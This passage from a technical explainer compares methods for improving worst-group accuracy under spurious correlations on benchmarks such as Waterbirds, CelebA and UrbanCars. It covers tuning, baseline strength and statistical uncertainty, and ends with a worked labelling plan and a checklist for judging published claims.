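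The baseline in this experiment is also harder to match than any available in practice, because it uses the test set to choose when to stop training. The comparison doesn't include stopping by worst-group *validation* accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the five-point loss on CelebA a group-labelled validation set would recover.

In experiments that bear more directly on this question, Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy and again by worst-class accuracy, and report an average difference of less than two points. On Waterbirds, the two criteria gave the same test result for nine of 11 pretrained networks with Just Train Twice, and for seven of the 11 with ERM. But for ERM with the usual ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, selecting by worst-class accuracy lowered the result from 76.5% to 67.0%.

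With no group labels at any stage, Just Train Twice reached only 48.3% on CelebA, against 57.6% for ERM. The low score may be due to the range of settings searched rather than to worst-class selection. Yang and colleagues trained the first network for at least a fifth of 30,000 steps, which is more than two epochs on CelebA. Liu and colleagues got their best result after one epoch, a setting that worst-class selection could not choose because the search did not include it.

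LaBonte and colleagues' class-balancing experiments offer some further support, because worst-class and worst-group accuracy led to the same choice on all three datasets. Two methods from 2026, Kumar's perturbation test and Holstege and colleagues' whitened probes, use no group labels for training or tuning.

### Fitting with the labels or tuning with them

A project that has to collect group labels for tuning could also use them to train the model. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend this, and the benchmark results support it. DFR fits its last layer on the validation set, while Just Train Twice uses the same labels only for tuning. DFR's worst-group accuracy is higher by about six points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA. The two methods also differ in other ways, so not all of the gap comes from how they use the labels.

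If DFR refits its last layer on the whole validation set, those images can no longer provide an independent check of the final model's worst-group accuracy. Benchmarks have a separate test set for this, but a project whose only group-labelled images are in its validation set has none left for the check.

Tuning also uses up the labels, though less visibly. Suppose 50 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 85% on waterbirds on land, and someone keeps the one with the best score on the 133 validation images. If their errors were independent, the winner's validation score would be about 92% on average, because selection favours lucky models. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Neither approach can use the winning validation score as an estimate of accuracy on new images.

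Nested cross-validation solves most of this problem for DFR. It splits the labelled images into, say, five parts. For each part, it chooses the penalty and fits the last layer using only the other four, then scores the result on the part left out. Each image is used for testing once, and the final layer can still be fitted on all of them. The repetition takes little time because fitting a last layer is quick. For Just Train Twice or group DRO, the same check requires no retraining, because the candidate networks don't depend on the validation labels and only the choice between them has to be repeated.

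A very small set of group labels may be enough to train on even when it is too small to measure worst-group accuracy reliably. *Spread Spurious Attribute*, which trains a network to predict the attribute, reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a twentieth of the validation labels, including eight blond men. Just Train Twice reached 82.2% when tuned on a set of that size. The difference is about eight test images, or 1.2 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that training on the labels works better than tuning with them. Confirming the 86.7% required CelebA's test set, because an accuracy at that level measured on eight men has a standard error of 12 points.

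## Choosing a method and checking a claimed gain

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same number of tuning trials. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods this way, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark.

### Seven methods with the same number of trials

The table gives worst-group test accuracy with the standard deviation over five runs. The running times are medians per epoch, averaged over four benchmarks.

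| Method | Trains with group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 ± 7.7% | 85.6 ± 0.2% | 74 |
| Class reweighting (RWY) | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 39 |
| Class subsampling (SUBY) | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 19 |
| Group reweighting (RWG) | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 33 |
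| Group subsampling (SUBG) | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 39 |

They used the Alexander-Govern test to check whether several averages with unequal spreads could all be equal. They ran it separately on the four methods that train without group labels and the three that train with them. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the differences within each set were not significant at the 5% level, so these results give no good evidence that Just Train Twice or class reweighting beats ERM on images.

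Two tests on the text benchmarks were significant. One reflects group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. The other, on CivilComments, compares the methods that don't use group labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues name SUBY as the exception there, but the test doesn't show which method differs, and ERM's 61.3% is also well below Just Train Twice's 67.8%.

All three methods that train with group labels beat ERM on all four benchmarks, but the margins are small on the image benchmarks. Group subsampling leads ERM by 23 test images on Waterbirds, and group DRO leads it by 13 images of blond men on CelebA. Each gap is slightly less than two standard errors, using the formula for independent samples.

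The same number of trials covers a larger share of the possible settings for some methods than for others. On the image benchmarks, ERM has 105 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, so 50 draws cover up to half of them. Just Train Twice adds six values of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and three of $T$, which makes 1,890 combinations, so 50 draws cover less than 3%. Its low score on CelebA is therefore a result for a fixed number of trials, and a longer search might find a better one.

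Running times also need careful comparison, because an epoch of SUBG has far fewer images than an epoch of group DRO. On CelebA, SUBG's best model had trained on about 45,000 images, counting repeats, and group DRO's on about 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, the figures were 39,000 and 29,000, so SUBG had no advantage. SUBG saves the most time when the training set is large and the rarest group is small.

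### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.0001, a penalty of 0.001 and batches of four images, with training stopped at around epoch 257. Liu and colleagues had reported 72.6%, so the wider search that raised ERM to 79.7% on CelebA evidently helped on Waterbirds too. Neither result depends on one lucky combination, since the fifth-best ERM configuration still reached 79.4% on Waterbirds and 75.4% on CelebA.

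The choice of baseline changes the apparent benefit of the other methods:

| Method and benchmark | Gain over ERM in Liu and colleagues | Gain over ERM in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 33.9 points | −4.1 points |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 14.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 41.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 18.8 points | 1.6 points |

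On CelebA, the wider search improved ERM almost as much as Just Train Twice had improved on the weaker baseline. If a paper reports 80% worst-group accuracy on CelebA against an ERM baseline of 47%, tuning ERM might therefore have produced the same gain.

The larger gains still matter to someone who trains ERM with common settings. That person may well get close to the 46.9% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues got on CelebA, and would benefit from switching to Just Train Twice. But the strong ERM scores and the Just Train Twice scores both require group-labelled validation data, so anyone able to tune one method could tune the other. The gain over a weak baseline combines the effects of the method and the tuning, and only the method's effect is a reason to choose it.

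### Which kinds of shift the methods help with

The 12 datasets in the study by Yang and colleagues cover more than spurious correlations. The researchers sort them by the main way in which groups differ between training and test data, and distinguish three kinds of shift besides spurious correlation: attribute imbalance, where some values of the attribute are rare in training; class imbalance, where some labels are rare in training; and attribute generalisation, where some values of the attribute appear only at test time.

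"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" reports results from more than 10,000 trained models. It tests 16 random hyperparameter configurations per method and runs the best one three times. Its main results use no group labels at any stage, so methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead.

Under those conditions, existing methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance. They improved little on ERM for attribute imbalance and tended to do worse than ERM on attribute generalisation. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the layers before it. The table shows the change in average worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

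| Kind of shift | Balancing the earlier layers | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This supports last-layer retraining for the first two kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ERM's features are not good enough for attribute imbalance, but a gain of 1.1 is weak evidence for that.

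DFR had the highest average over the 12 datasets, with 66.2% against 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Its lead over ERM comes entirely from four datasets, CheXpert (34 points), Waterbirds (20), CelebA (16) and CXRMultisite (11). On the other eight, DFR averaged 0.6 points below ERM. The Waterbirds gain depends on that dataset's balanced validation set.

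Higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision of any class, and they report the same inverse relation for many other measures. But accuracy on a group-balanced test set rose with worst-group accuracy.

This can happen on the CelebA test set, which has 180 blond and 7,535 non-blond men. Suppose one classifier recognises 47% of the blond men and calls 0.5% of the non-blond men blond. It makes 85 correct and 38 wrong predictions of "blond", a precision of 69% among men. A second classifier recognises 88% of the blond men but calls 5% of the non-blond men blond. It makes 158 correct and 377 wrong predictions, a precision of 30%. The second classifier has much better worst-group accuracy, but this many false alarms might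 make a medical test unusable.

### When benchmarks disagree

A method that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the scores published by Yang and colleagues across datasets. Methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs in 60 classes and six kinds of setting. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

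Much of the ranking of methods on NICO++ could be noise. The dataset's 17,483 test images fall into as many as 360 groups, or about 49 per group, and the worst group is probably much smaller. Bell and colleagues list scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% from their own runs, which match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. That would fit three runs on a group of 15 images. An accuracy measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 12 points, twice the standard deviation of 5.8 points between methods.

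Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that test similar things should rank methods similarly. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

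Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with group reweighting. If reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, $K$ is high and the spurious correlation was a large part of the problem. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It is −0.47 for NICO++, so reweighting doesn't help on that dataset.

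ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI failed the third, but that result is doubtful because Bell and colleagues compared it mostly with image benchmarks, and they say that values of $K$ from image and text models can't be compared. They also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because pairing hair colour with a binary gender label can harm people whom the label doesn't fit.

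For a new dataset, they recommend computing $K$, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new and comparing the recommended method with two fixed choices, group DRO and ReSample (another name for RWG). The recommended method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets, counting one tie. But its average over all eight was 71.8%, against 71.5% for group DRO and 72.3% for ReSample, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer this procedure to simple group balancing.

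### Images with two spurious attributes

Waterbirds has one spurious attribute by construction, but real images often have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to test this case. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore mismatch the car in only 0.25% of images, or ten of the 4,000 in each class.

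Li and colleagues trained each method with labels for the background, the object or both. The next table converts their results into accuracies.

| Method | Attribute labelled | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Both, for tuning | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
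| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| SUBG | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| SUBG | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| SUBG | Both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| DFR | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When group DRO balanced the backgrounds, accuracy on images with an unusual object fell from about 86% to 69%. Suppressing one spurious attribute had increased the model's reliance on the other. The effect was stronger with SUBG, especially when only the object had labels.

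The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 500 test images, so each accuracy in the table is computed from about 125 of them, and most have a standard error of three or four points. The changes for group DRO and SUBG are much larger than this. DFR loses only three or four points on the unlabelled attribute, which could be noise.

Group DRO largely solved the problem when given labels for both attributes, but its average accuracy fell by six points. SUBG improved less because its balanced training set had only 80 images, ten from each of the eight groups.

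Just Train Twice has no attribute labels to choose between, but the stopping time of its first network has a similar effect. After one epoch of ERM on UrbanCars, 82.6% of the predictions matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When the first network trained for one epoch, the final network reached 87.8% accuracy on unusual backgrounds, better than ERM. When the first network trained for two, accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell to 71.3%, while accuracy on unusual objects rose to 89.3%.

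Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has the strength

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The classifier is right on a group if the core feature and the spurious features that agree with the label have a greater total strength than the spurious features that disagree. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of images, which gives it a strength of 2.2, and the background and the object each agree in 95%, which gives each a strength of 2.9.

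| Group | Total evidence before | Total after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual object only | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Both unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.7 (rounded) | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |

The classifier initially gets the first group right because the background compensates for the misleading object. Removing the background makes it get that group wrong. The evidence for the second group improves, but not enough to change the prediction. In this model, removing a spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can make the classifier get a group wrong that it previously got right.

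The UrbanCars results follow this closely. In all six rows where only one attribute has labels, accuracy on images with two unusual attributes rose, even where the figure in another column fell. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show this damage. However, the theory assumes that training completely removes the feature's influence. In a simulation where Alavi altered the feature in only half the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

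Even a full table of group accuracies won't reveal the problem if nobody has identified the second attribute. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point about the usual tests, which check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts.

### Recent scores and larger pretrained networks

The next table sets some high scores from 2025 and 2026 beside earlier ones, with the network and the group labels behind each.

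| Method | Network | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) | ResNet-50 | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| ERM and DFR (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) | ConvNeXt Large | Last layer and tuning | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Embedding regularisation (Park and colleagues, 2025) | ResNet-50 | Training and tuning | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Cross-projection debiasing (2026) | ViT-B/16, mostly fixed | None on the training set | 90.8% | 91.8% |

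On CelebA, the method from Park and colleagues correctly classifies four or five more images of blond men than group DRO did in 2019, but their table also lists two other methods at 91.0% and 91.4%. The competitors' scores come from several papers, which may have tuned the methods differently.

Balancing can't supply examples of a group that is missing from the training data. On coloured digits with one group absent from training, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.6%, against 44.1% for group DRO and 9.7% for ERM. The dataset is simple and synthetic, so the result needs repeating on photographs.

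Alavi reports that a method without group labels beat methods that use them on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The method alters the suspected spurious feature in the training images, for instance by replacing the background. For these results, it could choose from a library of the exact operations that separate the parts of the benchmark images, which is at least as informative as group labels. When an image generator made the edits instead, the method beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

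Larger pretrained networks have raised worst-group accuracy more than new training methods have, at least on Waterbirds. There, ConvNeXt Large correctly classifies about 37 more worst-group images than the ResNet-50 with group DRO, a gap of more than four standard errors, though its pretraining data includes many of the bird types. On CelebA, it correctly classifies about six more images of blond men, a difference within sampling error.

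Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they switched from pretraining on ImageNet to pretraining on a larger version of it, and again when they used SWAG, a set of networks pretrained on Instagram photographs. But more data can also bring in other spurious correlations. Li and colleagues replaced objects' backgrounds with ones from random classes and measured the drop in accuracy. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet lost 5.4 points. The same architecture with SWAG pretraining lost 10.4 points when they trained only a new last layer, and 4.4 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

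They also found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions, lost only about four points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, so it had also learned the association. Its pretraining images include watermarked cartons. All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

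### A worked choice: 20,000 images and 40 in the rarest group

Suppose a team has 20,000 images with class labels. It has recorded the spurious attribute for 1,200 of them, chosen at random, and 40 of those belong to the rarest of four groups. That is about 3.3%, so the other 18,800 images should contain about 630 more examples from that group, with a 95% range of roughly 440 to 820. The team has enough rare examples to train on but has identified only 40 of them.

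The 1,200 labelled images should stay out of the first training run. The team can then use them for last-layer retraining, tuning and testing through nested cross-validation, as described in the previous section. If the images are split into five parts, each part contains about eight from the rarest group.

A sensible order of trials is:

1. Train perhaps ten ERM networks on the 18,800 images, with different learning rates and penalties, some with class-balanced sampling. Choose between them by worst-group accuracy within the cross-validation. This gives a strong baseline, and class balancing may be enough if the rarest group belongs to a rare class.
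2. Run DFR on one or two of these networks. During cross-validation, a balanced subset has 32 images per group, or 128 in total, and the final fit has 160, so the penalty and the averaging over subsets matter. Group DRO on the last layer is a good alternative because it can use all the labelled images.
3. Train a network to predict the attribute for the other 18,800 images, then use the predictions as group labels for SUBG or group DRO, as *Spread Spurious Attribute* did on CelebA with even fewer labels. The attribute predictor must not train on the images that will test the final model, so cross-validation means repeating the whole procedure five times.
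4. Try Just Train Twice only if these fail. It needs many full training runs to tune, and each choice between them would rest on about 32 images from the rarest group.

Fine-tuning the whole network on the 1,200 images is unlikely to help, since fine-tuning on a small balanced set did worse than DFR on both image benchmarks.

The result will be uncertain whichever method performs best. If the chosen model gets 32 of the 40 rare images right, its accuracy on them is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%. That interval assumes the cross-validated predictions are independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

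Comparing two models on the same images is more informative. Suppose DFR corrects ten of ERM's mistakes in the rarest group and makes two new ones. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fair evidence of an improvement. A split of 6 to 2 would be very weak evidence, because one at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time. Trying several methods and keeping the best makes it more likely that the winner leads by chance, so the team should decide in advance which comparison counts.

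If DFR's lead is unclear, labeling more images will probably help more than trying another method. Suppose the rarest group belongs to a class that makes up 20% of the data. One in six images of that class is then in the group, so recording the attribute for 720 more images of the class should find about 120 from the group. That would raise the group from 40 to 160 images and cut the standard error from 6.3 to 3.2 points. The team should pick these images at random within the class. Picking the ones a model gets wrong would find rare examples faster, but it would make the test unusually hard.

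A second suspicious attribute is also worth recording for the same 1,200 images. Some combinations will be too rare to measure, but a large drop in accuracy on one of the others would show that the chosen method has strengthened the second correlation.

### Checks for a published claim

- Look at the ERM baseline first. With a ResNet-50 and group-labelled validation data, ERM can reach about 85% on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA. If the baseline is far lower, compare the new method with these figures as well.
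- Find out whether the researchers ran and tuned the competing methods themselves or copied the scores, and how many settings each method had to search.
- List all the information the method uses, including group labels for tuning, a balanced validation set and any tool that can alter the spurious attribute.
- Check that the compared methods start from the same pretrained network.
- Convert the gap into test images from the worst group. On CelebA, one percentage point is fewer than two blond men.
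- Check how the researchers chose the reported model. The best test accuracy during a run is too optimistic, and a small spread between runs says nothing about the size of the test set.
- Ask for the accuracy of every group and the precision of every class, preferably on a second dataset with a different kind of shift.
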